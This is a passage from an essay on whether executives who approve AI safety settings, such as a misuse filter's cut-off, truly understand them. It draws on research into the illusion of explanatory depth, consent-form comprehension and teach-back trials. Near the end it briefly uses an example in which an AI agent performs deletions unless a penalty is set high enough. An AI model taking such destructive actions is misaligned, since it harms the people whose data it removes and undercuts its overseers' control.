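Studies by Alter and colleagues suggested that abstract, big-picture thinking strengthens the illusion. This explanation would fit executives especially well, but it has less support than the others. Körner and colleagues later found no reliable link between abstract thinking and the illusion, and when they examined the statistical results of the earlier studies, they found little evidence of a real effect. Telling approvers to think more concretely might be good advice for other reasons, but there is little reason to expect it to remove the illusion.

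### Explaining a policy without changing one's mind

In 2013, Philip Fernbach and three colleagues applied the method to politics by asking people to explain in detail how policies would work. According to their summary, which Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, people who explained a policy rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy had neither effect. In another experiment, explaining how a policy would work made people less likely to donate to groups campaigning on the issue.

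These results involve two separate claims, that explaining something lowers people's ratings of how well they understand it and that it changes what they want to do. If both were true, asking approvers to explain a threshold would be an easy safety measure, because those who couldn't explain it would become more cautious about signing.

The second claim has not replicated well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran two preregistered replications of the experiment comparing mechanisms with reasons (306 and 405 people) and one of the donation experiment (343 people). Participants again reported less understanding after explaining how a policy worked. But none of the key effects was statistically significant, and people's positions did not become reliably more moderate. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a record of replications, lists this attempt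 and a later one by Walker and colleagues (2023) as failures.

People understandably keep their positions. Someone can discover that they don't know how a carbon tax would work and still want one because they care about the climate. Choosing a threshold also involves values, such as how many blocked users are worth one more caught request. An approver who has just failed to explain the filter may still prefer fewer false alarms and sign. The company would have to decide in advance how a failed explanation affects the approval, since it can't rely on the approver to have second thoughts and stop.

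The difference between reasons and mechanisms is useful even though the political effect failed to replicate. A memo in favour of the higher cut-off might contain excellent reasons, such as that customers are complaining and reviewers are overworked. An approver could repeat all of them without knowing that missed harmful requests would triple. Understanding what the setting does means being able to answer "What will happen to a harmful request if we do this?" and not just "Why should we do this?"

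Failing to explain something may also change how people treat advice. In earlier work that Meyers and colleagues describe, people who had tried to explain an economic issue revised their opinions more after hearing a consensus from economists than after hearing the same consensus from members of the public. The same was true of people who had tried to explain how a helicopter takes off. An approver who has just failed to explain a filter might become more willing to accept the engineer's recommendation. That helps if the engineer is right, but if the engineer has made a mistake, the company has made its approver less likely to question it.

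### Searching for an answer

Most approvers can look up anything they don't know, and looking things up also affects how people rate their own understanding. Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments in 2015 on searching the internet for explanations. People who had searched then rated their ability to explain other things more highly than people who hadn't. This happened even when the topics were unrelated to the searches, as Pacific Standard reported in *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge*, so the searchers had not simply learned the answers.

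The experiments ruled out several more ordinary explanations. Information Literacy (2015), a blog that reproduces the researchers' outline, lists controls for the time people spent, the content they saw and how freely they could search. Another experiment found that searching did not make people more confident in general. Searchers also expected their brains to be more active while they answered unrelated questions, which suggests they were thinking of knowledge in their own heads rather than what they could find online. The effect appeared even when the search turned up nothing.

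In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. A briefing sent to an approver may therefore inflate their confidence less than one they search for. Reading could still inflate it somewhat, because the comparison shows only that searching inflates it more.

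The search experiments and Meyers and colleagues' results suggest that self-ratings of understanding are rather easy to shift. People can rate their understanding of a topic higher after searching for information on something else, and lower after trying to explain something else, even though they have learned nothing about the topic in either case. An approver's answer to "How well do you understand this threshold?" could therefore depend on what they were doing just before the meeting.

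### Learning with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding directly. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used the programming language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half could consult an AI assistant that saw their code and could write the correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they had known about beforehand.

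Anthropic, where the study was done, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, where participants had to say what was wrong with a piece of code and why. That is worrying because an approver also has to notice when something presented as finished is wrong.

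Participants used the assistant in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants by six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug and check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
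| Had it write code, then asked questions about the result | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. The people who generated code and then asked about it scored more than twice as high as those who delegated everything, although they worked almost exactly the same way apart from the follow-up questions. But only two people were in that group, and participants chose their own way of working, so better programmers may simply ask better questions.

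The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is probably how they learned to debug. A person who reads an AI-written account of a threshold misses similar practice, such as trying to calculate the number of false alarms and getting it wrong. The comparison is inexact because the engineers had to produce something under time pressure, whereas an approver mainly has to judge it. The engineers' assistant was GPT-4o, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, and that model is far behind those that developers use now. A newer assistant might explain more clearly, or it might do so much of the work that its user has even less reason to think about it.

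Other evidence on AI and learning is patchy. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that AI reliably improves what people can do while they are using it. But most of the studies with millions of observations didn't measure learning, and the experiments that did had at most about a thousand participants. When an approver explains a threshold fluently with an assistant open, the explanation shows what the two can do together. The approver may be able to do much less alone, such as in a meeting where somebody proposes a different number.

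Shen and Tamkin's quiz scores don't measure whether people notice what they have failed to learn. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may believe they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access becomes easier. This is a reasonable extension of the search experiments, but the essay doesn't test it. A chatbot could also have a different effect from a search engine, because it answers in finished paragraphs and leaves the user little to piece together.

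Some users do notice a loss. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior developers said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported reading documentation less often when they used AI. But someone can know that AI makes their learning shallower in general and still be overconfident about a particular explanation they have just read.

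### The approver with a good summary

Before 2025, much of the work on the illusion and AI was about whether people understood an algorithm's decisions as well as a human's. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), for example, described an illusion of understanding human decisions better than algorithmic ones. This illusion could lead a company to choose a team of human reviewers over a filter because the reviewers' judgments seem easier to understand. But this does not settle whether explaining a filter clearly makes an approver overconfident about it.

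Physics teaching offers a closer parallel. Students often overestimate what they have learned, and *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that they are especially prone to this when someone explains things to them, as in an online video. They follow what happens and assume they also understand the mechanism. A polished summary could easily have the same effect on an approver. For example, an AI assistant might condense the proposal for the misuse filter into one sentence: "The higher cut-off reduces false alarms by 90% and still catches most harmful requests." Both halves are true and the sentence is easy to follow, but an approver could repeat it to the board without noticing that 30 harmful requests a day would get through instead of 10.

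A longer summary could and should include the figure for misses, but an approver who repeats it has shown only recall. Someone still has to ask the approver about a case the summary doesn't cover, and the assistant that wrote the summary shouldn't supply the answer.

If approvers are tested with an assistant that can produce the whole explanation, a good answer is evidence about the assistant rather than the approver. Shen and Tamkin's design avoids this problem by allowing AI during the work and removing it for the quiz. Removing it may seem unfair, since approvers will have an assistant at work. Ylikoski notes that scientists also think with external aids such as diagrams and instruments, and nobody expects them to do everything in their heads. For that reason, it seems sensible to let approvers keep the report and a calculator.

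Approvers also differ from most of the people in these experiments, who were students or online volunteers explaining zippers and toilets with little or nothing at stake. An approver may have worked with filters for years and explained them to a board several times, giving colleagues a chance to correct them each time. That should reduce at least one proposed cause of the illusion, lack of practice. But researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices. Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to it partly because they depend on specialists whose understanding they can't feel or easily test. An executive who relies on a safety team has the same problem, and may find it harder to judge the team's understanding than their own.

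Higher stakes might make approvers read more carefully than a student explaining how a toilet works for course credit, but might also make them slower to admit confusion. A participant loses nothing by lowering a rating from 4 to 3, but an executive who does so in front of the people who wrote the summary may have to delay a release.

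## Surveys of what people understand when they sign consent forms

Medical researchers have studied for decades how well people understand the consent forms they sign. People normally sign one before joining a clinical trial, and the signature has legal force. US regulations specify what the form must disclose. *Informed consent in oncology clinical trials* lists eight basic elements, including the purpose and procedures of the research, its foreseeable risks and the alternatives to taking part. Researchers must also assess whether people have understood, but according to *Making a decision about trial participation* they usually do so subjectively, and the guidelines focus more on the information than on what people understand of it. The rules for approvers similarly focus more on the information provided than on whether approvers understand it.

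### Thirty years of results

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) is the broadest review. It pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of 8 to 1,789 people. It left out studies that had tried to improve understanding, so the figures describe ordinary practice.

| What people had to understand | Share who did | 95% confidence interval |
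|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
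| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
| Success was uncertain | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| Could name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

The intervals are wide because results varied a good deal between studies, so the order of the middle rows means little. The difference between the top and bottom rows is more reliable because their intervals don't overlap.

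The two rows about risk differ by 12 points. Some people who passed a question about risks evidently couldn't have named one. The type of question probably matters here. People who had to answer in their own words did worse on the study's purpose, on their right to refuse or withdraw, and on naming a risk. Tam and colleagues suspect that questions with a fixed set of answers overestimate understanding, because people can choose an answer without thinking it through.

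Despite mandatory disclosure, understanding of these components did not change significantly over 30 years, or in the 20 years after the World Health Organization issued guidelines on good practice in trials. Tam and colleagues suggest that understanding may have reached its maximum, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have been too weak to detect an improvement. Growing complexity would be the most worrying explanation for AI companies, because risk reports can also get longer and harder faster than people get better at explaining them.

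These figures come from publications up to October 2013. A 2024 paper was presented as an update, but PLOS One retracted it over concerns that someone had manipulated the publication process (*Retraction*, 2025).

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, used stricter criteria, including only the 14 studies that tested people's knowledge and made the questionnaire available. The share of participants who answered correctly about randomisation ranged from 10% in one study to 96% in a subgroup of another. The review concludes that only a small minority of patients understood randomisation, placebos and risks. That is too pessimistic about randomisation, since roughly half the participants or more answered correctly in most of the studies that covered it. Because the results vary so widely, there is no standard failure rate from medicine that can be applied to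 people who approve AI safety settings.

One of the 14 studies let people with multiple sclerosis search the consent form while they answered. Even so, the share of correct answers about benefits ranged from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether people found the relevant passage. An approver could therefore fail a comprehension check even with the risk report open.

### "A 50:50 chance"

A randomised trial assigns people to treatments at random, so that the groups differ only in their treatment and not in how ill they were to begin with. Random assignment is the item in the table closest to a safety setting, because it is a rule that determines what happens to people.

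Patients often know the words used to describe random assignment, but some still misunderstand how it works. *Patient experiences of participation in a radical thoracic surgical trial* reports interviews with people in a trial of surgery for mesothelioma, a cancer. Many used phrases such as "a 50:50 chance", yet six did not fully understand how the trial assigned treatments. Three of them thought a doctor had chosen what was best for the patient, and two thought a computer had done so. One patient who got surgery believed it was because of a good response to earlier treatment. A cancer patient interviewed for *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* correctly recalled hearing about "computer random selection", but thought this meant the computer would assess the patient's condition and choose the more appropriate treatment.

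Patients may misunderstand trials partly because of how recruiters explain them. *An observational study showed that explaining randomization using gambling-related metaphors* draws on 73 recorded consultations from five British trials that had trouble recruiting or expected to. In one consultation in ten, the recruiter never mentioned randomisation. In most, recruiters described how the trial would allocate treatments, but they rarely explained why, and often only after a patient asked. When a recruiter mentioned a computer, some patients assumed they would get the treatment that was "best for them".

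An approver could make a similar mistake about the misuse filter. Someone who hears that "the classifier decides which requests to block" may think it judges each request on its merits, when it only compares a score with a cut-off. That approver could state the cut-off correctly and still expect the filter to make sensible exceptions.

But people may find randomisation hard to understand because they expect doctors to choose treatments, rather than because mechanisms in general are hard to understand. The freedom to quit, by contrast, is familiar from everyday life. Some safety settings are also counterintuitive, such as a filter with a 1% error rate whose alarms are almost all false, but others aren't. The surveys give reason to test approvers hardest on the parts of a setting that clash with what they would naturally assume.

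### Testing people and asking them

The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC), which Joffe and colleagues published in 2001 for cancer trials, tests people's understanding and separately asks them to rate it. In Part A, people mark each statement about the trial as true or false, or say they don't know. A right answer earns 100 points, "don't know" earns 50 and a wrong answer earns nothing. In Part B, people rate how well they understood various aspects of the trial on a five-point scale, which also converts to 0–100. Each part's score is the average across its questions.

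When "don't know" earns half marks, a person who gets 60% of the questions right and admits ignorance on the rest scores 80, the same as a person who gets 80% right and is confidently wrong about the rest. The difference matters for a safety setting, because the first person knows what to ask about and the second might act on a false belief. A check for approvers should probably record wrong answers and "don't know" separately.

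Fons-Martinez, Murciano-Gamborino and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Informed Consent/Assent in Clinical Trials Among Pregnant Women, Minors, and Adults*, used adapted versions of QuIC with 1,757 people in Spain, the United Kingdom and Romania. Participants read or watched material about an imaginary vaccine trial and could keep it open while they answered. The researchers had designed the material with help from members of the public. The children's version of the questionnaire had no "don't know" option. Shiono, Zheng and colleagues (2014), in *Participants’ understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures*, surveyed 376 healthy women who had just joined a real trial in Japan testing whether ultrasound improves breast cancer screening.

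| Group | Tested (part A) | Self-rated (part B) |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 12–13, three countries | 83.3 | 85.2 |
| Pregnant women, three countries | 82.2 | 87.9 |
| Other adults, three countries | 84.8 | 88.9 |
| Healthy women, Japan | 78.2 | 82.2 |

In every group, people rated their understanding two to six points higher than they scored. This doesn't establish that they were overconfident by that much, because a rating of "generally understood" doesn't naturally correspond to a particular number of correct answers. The averages in both studies look reassuring, but between 12% and 16% of each group in the three-country study scored below 70.

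Answers to single questions show a clearer gap between what people thought they understood and what they did understand. In Japan, 78.2% of the women said they understood the trial's risks generally or very well, but only 14.1% correctly rejected the statement that the trial carried no additional risks or discomforts compared with standard screening. Almost half agreed with it, and most of the others were unsure. The statement is an imperfect test, because some women in the trial had only an ordinary mammogram and could reasonably have thought they faced no extra risk or discomfort. It is also negatively worded and had to be rejected, and Fons-Martinez and colleagues found that such items did badly in their study too. Even allowing for both problems, many of these women were surer about the risks than their answers justified, which the average of 78 doesn't show.

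*Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies and found that researchers used QuIC more than any other tool, although there is limited evidence that it measures understanding well. QuIC takes about seven minutes, which may explain its popularity. One of the better-validated alternatives takes 56 minutes and requires a researcher to review a recording of the consent discussion. Researchers also defined "understanding" differently across the studies, and measured anything from recall to satisfaction.

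Shiono and colleagues also measured how consistent the answers were within each part of QuIC, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The self-ratings scored 0.89 and the test answers only 0.57. One interpretation is that a general feeling of having understood affects all of a person's ratings, while knowing one fact does not reliably mean knowing another. If so, an approver who knows the filter's detection rate may well not know its false-alarm rate, but could feel that they understand both equally well.

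### Confidence that says little about the person

*Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă et al., 2026) reports a study of 275 Romanian adults from the first half of 2026. Participants read an online description of an imaginary diagnostic procedure, answered eight multiple-choice questions, and rated their own understanding from 1 to 5. On average they got 6.81 questions right (85%) and rated themselves 4.22 (84% of the maximum), so as a group they judged their understanding roughly correctly.

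Individuals' ratings of their own understanding were only weakly related to their scores, with a correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures followed bell curves, the more confident of two people picked at random would have the better score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true relationship could be somewhat stronger, because most people scored near the top and so their scores varied little. Even so, a company that asked two executives how well they understood a threshold and let the more confident one sign would not be choosing much better than at random.

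People's understanding also wasn't detectably related to whether they would sign. The 56% who said they would, the 38% who said it depended and the 6% who said they wouldn't had similar scores. Nobody was going to have the procedure, so people may have answered casually. But the result fits with the failed replications of the political experiments, where poor understanding also didn't reliably make people hold back.

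### The question most families got wrong

*Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (Chan, Silberman and colleagues, 2025) compared a consent video with a written form at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto. The 175 participants were patients aged 10 to 18 and caregivers. They learned about a registry that collects medical data for research, then answered 12 true/false questions. Eleven were factual, and participants got about 90% of these right whether they had watched the video or read the form. The other required them to infer whether the person was eligible to join. Only 35% got it right, with almost no difference between the formats.

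People who guess on a true/false question are right about half the time. Sixty-two of the 175 (35%) answered this one correctly, and guessing would produce a score that low less than once in 10,000 attempts. Chan and colleagues suggest that inference questions are inherently harder, or that neither format made eligibility clear. But difficulty alone should only have lowered the score towards 50%, so something led people to the wrong answer.

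They may simply have tended to say yes. The registry was for children with juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which only 20 of the 76 patients had, so most weren't eligible. If every patient had said yes, about 26% would have been right, which isn't far from the actual result.

Some people may have said yes because they were given the consent form in a clinic, assumed it was meant for them, and did not apply the stated criteria to their own case. Approvers could make the same mistake. For example, an executive asked to sign off a threshold for a new model may assume that the threshold covers that model.

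The question may also have been faulty. Participants were asked "are you eligible to participate in the study?" while they were taking part in a study comparing videos and forms. Every patient and caregiver with an appointment at the clinic was eligible for that comparison, so "yes" was correct if they thought the question was about it. A parent might also have wondered whether "you" meant them or their child, and 16 of the patients didn't have a diagnosis yet.

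Both problems probably contributed, and a single question can't separate them. A question about somebody else would have been clearer, such as "A girl with lupus wants to join the registry. Can she?" Asking people for a reason would also have helped, because someone who says "yes, I'm already doing it" has misread the question rather than the consent form. Likewise, when most approvers miss a question on a check, the company should find out how they read it before concluding that they don't understand the setting.

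The 90% on factual questions is also less impressive than it looks. People who knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest would get 90% right. And a participant could score 11 out of 12 and still be wrong about whether the registry had any use for them.

### Patients and approvers

Approvers have some advantages over patients. They aren't usually ill, and Tam and colleagues found that critically ill people were less likely to understand a study's nature or benefits, or to name a risk. But health alone may not help much. The healthy Japanese women averaged 78.2 on part A of QuIC, close to the 77.8 average in Joffe and colleagues' original study, although the two versions had different questions. Approvers also answer when they sign, whereas some consent surveys questioned people months or years later, when they had had time to forget.

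Education should help more, particularly with mechanisms. In the pooled studies, people with less education were less likely to understand randomisation and placebos. But university education made no detectable difference in the Romanian survey. The 23 participants there who worked in healthcare scored slightly lower than everyone else (6.22 against 6.86), though with so few of them the difference could be due to chance.

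Experience of signing may not help either. In the three-country study, people who said they had been in a real clinical trial scored lower than those who hadn't. Fons-Martinez and colleagues suggest that returning participants thought they already knew the information and missed important parts of it. If so, executives who approve thresholds every few months might do the same. But only 142 people reported such experience, and the researchers didn't test this explanation. Some participants may instead have answered the whole survey carelessly, scoring low and wrongly ticking the box for earlier trials.

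Having staff to ask helps approvers only if they ask. Patients can ask questions too, but mostly don't. In Japan, 90% of the women said they had had enough opportunity to ask, but fewer than 3% sought further explanation. In a Canadian study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, 10% of participants admitted they had been afraid to ask. Approvers have more standing than patients, so fear may hold them back less, but they still have to notice that they are missing something. People who overestimate their understanding have no obvious reason to ask for help. In an Argentine study from the same review, 51% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% showed a high level when tested.

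Some people in the consent surveys were deciding for others, as approvers do. Parents or guardians made up 34 of the 135 groups in the pooled studies. But parents know the child and will live with the result, whereas an approver may never meet anyone harmed by a missed request. Who bears the risk matters less for predicting how many approvers would misunderstand a setting than for deciding how much misunderstanding to accept. A patient who signs without understanding mainly risks their own health, and some would defend their right to do so, but the people put at risk by a badly chosen threshold have usually not agreed to it.

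## Trials of teach-back, quizzes and other ways to check understanding

The consent surveys show what people understand after the ordinary consent process. Researchers have also run trials in which some people get something extra, such as a video, a quiz or a request to explain the procedure back to the doctor, and others get only the ordinary process.

One of these trials involved 99 people about to have spinal injections. One group had to repeat 12 key points without a mistake before the doctor would accept their consent. They averaged 7.4 out of 10 on a questionnaire, compared with 5.5 for people who had only the usual conversation. Restating the points seems to have helped, but a third group did about as well (7.3) after looking at diagrams of the same points, without having to repeat anything. The people who had repeated every point correctly still lost about a quarter of the marks.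 Some of those lost marks may reflect forgetting or awkward questions, but an approver who can recite a briefing perfectly may still be unable to answer questions about it.

### How teach-back works

*Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as a loop of explanation, restatement and correction that continues until the listener gets it right. The listener can also demonstrate a skill instead of describing it. In a hospital study of 42 people with asthma or chronic lung disease, 86% used an inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back, and the remaining six or so did after a second.

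The wording of the request matters too. *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and colleagues, 2022) gives two endings to a conversation about gallbladder surgery. In the ordinary one, the doctor asks "What questions do you have?", answers them, and asks for consent. In the teach-back version, the doctor first says "I want to make sure I explained this to you well" and asks the patient to state the risks, benefits and alternatives in their own words. The doctor then corrects any mistakes and asks for the whole account again.

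For the misuse filter, "Are you comfortable with the new cut-off?" is a poor prompt because an approver can say yes without knowing what it does. A better one is "I'd like to check that I've explained this properly. If we raise the cut-off tomorrow, what will change for harmful requests, and what will change for harmless ones?" An approver who answers that the filter will catch more of both has misread the word "stricter", and the engineer can correct this and ask again.

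Doctors present teach-back as a check on their own explanation so that patients don't feel they are taking an exam. The same framing would probably make the conversation easier with a senior executive, but it would be slightly misleading if the company meant to withhold the approval after a bad answer. In most of the medical trials nobody could fail, because the doctor just kept explaining. The trials are therefore better evidence about teach-back as a way of teaching than as a test people must pass before they can approve something.

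The main alternative is test/feedback, in which people take a quiz and then learn which answers were wrong. A quiz is easier to mark, and a company can compare one approver's answers with another's. But people can tell from the questions what the examiner thinks is important, and they can guess the answers. Other methods, such as a longer discussion, a simpler form or a video, may improve the explanation but don't require anyone to show that they understood it, so they aren't comprehension checks, although a company might reasonably use them before one.

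### The trials up to 2010

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions from randomised trials. The trials used tests of very different difficulty, so the reviewers pooled what results they could as *standardised mean differences*, meaning the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 means that the average person in the higher-scoring group does better than about 69% of the other group.

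The median gains in the table come from the scores that the review lists for each trial, leaving out three interventions without scores.

| Intervention | Number | Significantly better than the comparison | Median gain, percentage points | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video or computer | 16 | 5 (31%) | 4 | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) |
| Simpler or redesigned form | 22 | 9 (41%) | 3 | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) |
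| Longer discussion | 6 | 3 (50%) | 10.5 | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) |
| Test/feedback | 3 | 1 (33%) | 11 | Not pooled |
| Other | 7 | 2 (29%) | 0 | Not pooled |

Simpler forms have by far the largest pooled effect, at 1.73. Taken literally, that means the average person with a simplified form did better than 96% of people with the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with a median gain of 3 points. The pooled figure comes from 11 studies, and in eight of them the trial people were asked about was hypothetical. In the three studies of real trials, the effect was 0.57 and the confidence interval just included zero. An AI company that rewrote its risk reports in plainer language might help its approvers a little, but it shouldn't expect an effect close to 1.73.

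The figure for longer discussions is uncertain for another reason. The review's summary gives 0.53, but its main text gives 1.03 for the same analysis. Either figure would be a worthwhile improvement, and the raw scores also suggest that talking to people helps.

The three test/feedback interventions raised scores by 10, 11 and 20 points. Counting only significant results makes this approach look weak, but the two smaller gains came from comparisons with 24 and 32 people, where even a fairly large improvement can be due to chance. It is fairer to conclude that researchers had hardly tested quizzes by 2010 than that quizzes had failed.

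Those two small comparisons came from the same study of patients with mental illness. Staff asked scripted questions while they went through the consent information. In one version they waited for the patient to answer before giving the correct answer, and in the other they immediately answered the question themselves. Patients gained 10 points with the first version and 11 with the second. If that held up in a larger study, the benefit would come mostly from hearing the important points again, and having to answer would add little. The company would still learn something from the approver's answers, which it can't do if the engineer supplies them.

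Nishimura and colleagues also found a flaw in many other quiz studies, which is why so few qualified for the review. Researchers often give a second quiz only to people who failed the first. If 100 people guess on one true/false question, about 50 get it wrong. If those 50 guess again, about 25 get it right, and the study would record an improvement although nobody had learned anything.

### Does asking for an explanation help?

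Teach-back and quizzes did better in later trials. Between 2008 and 2018, researchers tested 60 ways of improving consent to surgery and other medical procedures. Compared with the usual process, 23 of the 43 interventions that only presented information significantly improved understanding, as did 7 of the 9 that were interactive but included no check, and all 8 that included a quiz or teach-back.

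A result of eight out of eight is compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. All the trials had at least some risk of bias, and 44% had a high risk. More importantly, a tiny improvement counts the same as a large one.

In the largest trial of teach-back among those eight, the method improved comprehension only slightly. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) covered 575 patients at seven hospitals for American veterans. When a patient was ready to sign, the consent software prompted the doctor to have them recount what they had heard. Patients who did so scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, against 68.2% for the others. The test had about 25 questions, so the average patient got less than one more question right. Teach-back took only 2.6 extra minutes, but it left most of the patients' misunderstandings uncorrected.

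Seely and colleagues reported a larger effect in a much smaller experiment. Medical students played surgeons, and 34 volunteers played patients with gallstones and then answered ten true/false questions. Those who had gone through teach-back averaged 8.35 and the others 7.38. However, only five volunteers correctly answered the question about changes in bowel habits after the operation, all of them in the teach-back group. The other 12 people in that group got it wrong even though they had talked through the operation twice.

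The teach-back conversations lasted 147 seconds longer on average, an increase of nearly 40%. The students used that time to go over the key points again and make specific corrections. The experiment can't show whether the volunteers learned from putting things in their own words or from hearing a second explanation. To find out, the researchers would have needed to give the control group another two and a half minutes of explanation without asking them to say anything. The veterans' trial has the same problem, because its doctors could also add explanation after hearing what a patient said.

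The wider medical evidence is more positive but harder to interpret. Talevski and colleagues collected 20 studies of teach-back, and 19 reported a benefit. Only nine of the studies were randomised trials, and the reviewers rated seven of the 20 as weak. Several combined teach-back with a lot of other help. In one Iranian study, women with breast cancer attended eight to eleven education sessions of one and a half to two hours each, and afterwards scored 62.9 on a happiness scale, compared with 29.8 for the comparison group. Asking them to repeat what they had learned probably accounted for little of that difference.

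### Adding a video

Recent trials have mostly tested video. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,535 people who were considering a real heart-health study to one of four online consent processes. All four groups got an 11-page text, and three also got a video of about 13.5 minutes, presented by a doctor in one group, by an actor playing a patient in another, and as an animation in the third.

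| Consent process | Agreed to join | Scored at least 5 out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.2% | 87.3% |
| Text and doctor video | 62.4% | 85.9% |
| Text and patient video | 53.0% | 87.2% |
| Text and animation | 57.8% | 83.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But only people who had agreed to join took the quiz, so it didn't measure understanding among those who dropped out, perhaps because they were confused. Most of the quiz also covered general matters such as the right to withdraw. Since 87% of people passed with text alone, a video could have raised the pass rate by at most 13 percentage points.

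Video has done better with patients facing an operation. *An informational video for informed consent improves patient comprehension* (von Hertzberg-Boelch, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit before hip replacement. In a French trial with 843 heart patients, adding a five-minute animation to the usual consent process raised the average score from 9.5 to 11.8 out of 16. *Video-enhanced informed consent improves patient comprehension in reverse total shoulder arthroplasty* also reports an improvement, but its researchers assigned patients by surgery date. Patients who had surgery between April and August 2023 saw the video, and those who had it between October 2023 and January 2025 did not, so other changes at the hospital could have affected the result.

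The trials differ in too many ways to say exactly when video works. It may help most when people have to picture something unfamiliar, such as an artery or a joint. An animation of requests passing through the misuse filter, with harmless requests setting off almost all the alarms, might help an approver in the same way. The company would still not know what the approver had understood.

### Learning the answers to the quiz

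When people retake the same quiz after being corrected, their second score may only measure whether they remember the corrections. The problem is severe with true/false questions, because anyone told that an answer was wrong also learns the right one. A person who understood nothing could get every question right the second time.

Two of the most impressive results for test/feedback are open to this objection. In the trial with the 20-point gain, elderly volunteers repeated the quiz up to three times if they got anything wrong. In *The Knowledge Test Feedback Interventions (KTFI) increases knowledge level*, Kesänen, Valkeapää and colleagues studied 100 people waiting for surgery on a narrowed spinal canal. Half of them took a 27-item test, received a corrected copy, and then discussed it with a nurse by telephone. When they came into hospital, they averaged 21.6 out of 27, against 15.4 for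 patients who had only the routine preparation. This effect is far larger than the one in the veterans' trial, but the score again came from a 27-item test, apparently the same one whose answers the first group had already seen.

Even so, a patient who remembers what to do if a wound becomes infected has gained something useful, wherever they learned it. The nurse also discussed the gaps in patients' knowledge with them, rather than just giving them the answers. But the result can't show how well the same patients would have answered questions they hadn't seen.

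A trial of a ten-minute video about hysterectomy partly avoided the problem of remembered answers. In it, 120 women took four versions of the questionnaire at four different times, each in a different order. Scores rose by 15.1% with the video and by 5.2% without it. New wording alone may not be enough when testing approvers, because a person can recognise the same fact in another sentence. It's better to change the case so that the remembered answer becomes wrong.

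The deletion penalty makes this easy. An approver who has gone through the original example will have learned that raising the penalty from 1 to 3 doesn't reduce deletions, because the agent switches methods only at 4. Now suppose the safe method works 80% of the time instead of 60%. The switch point falls to

10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2

so raising the penalty from 1 to 3 would stop the deletions after all. Someone who had memorised "not at all" would get this wrong, while someone who had understood the comparison between the two methods could work it out.

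Teach-back is open to much the same objection. In Seely and colleagues' script, the patient gives the second account straight after the doctor's corrections, so they could succeed by repeating them. Asking for "your own words" makes this harder, but a fluent executive could rephrase a correction without being able to use it.

### What lasts and what changes

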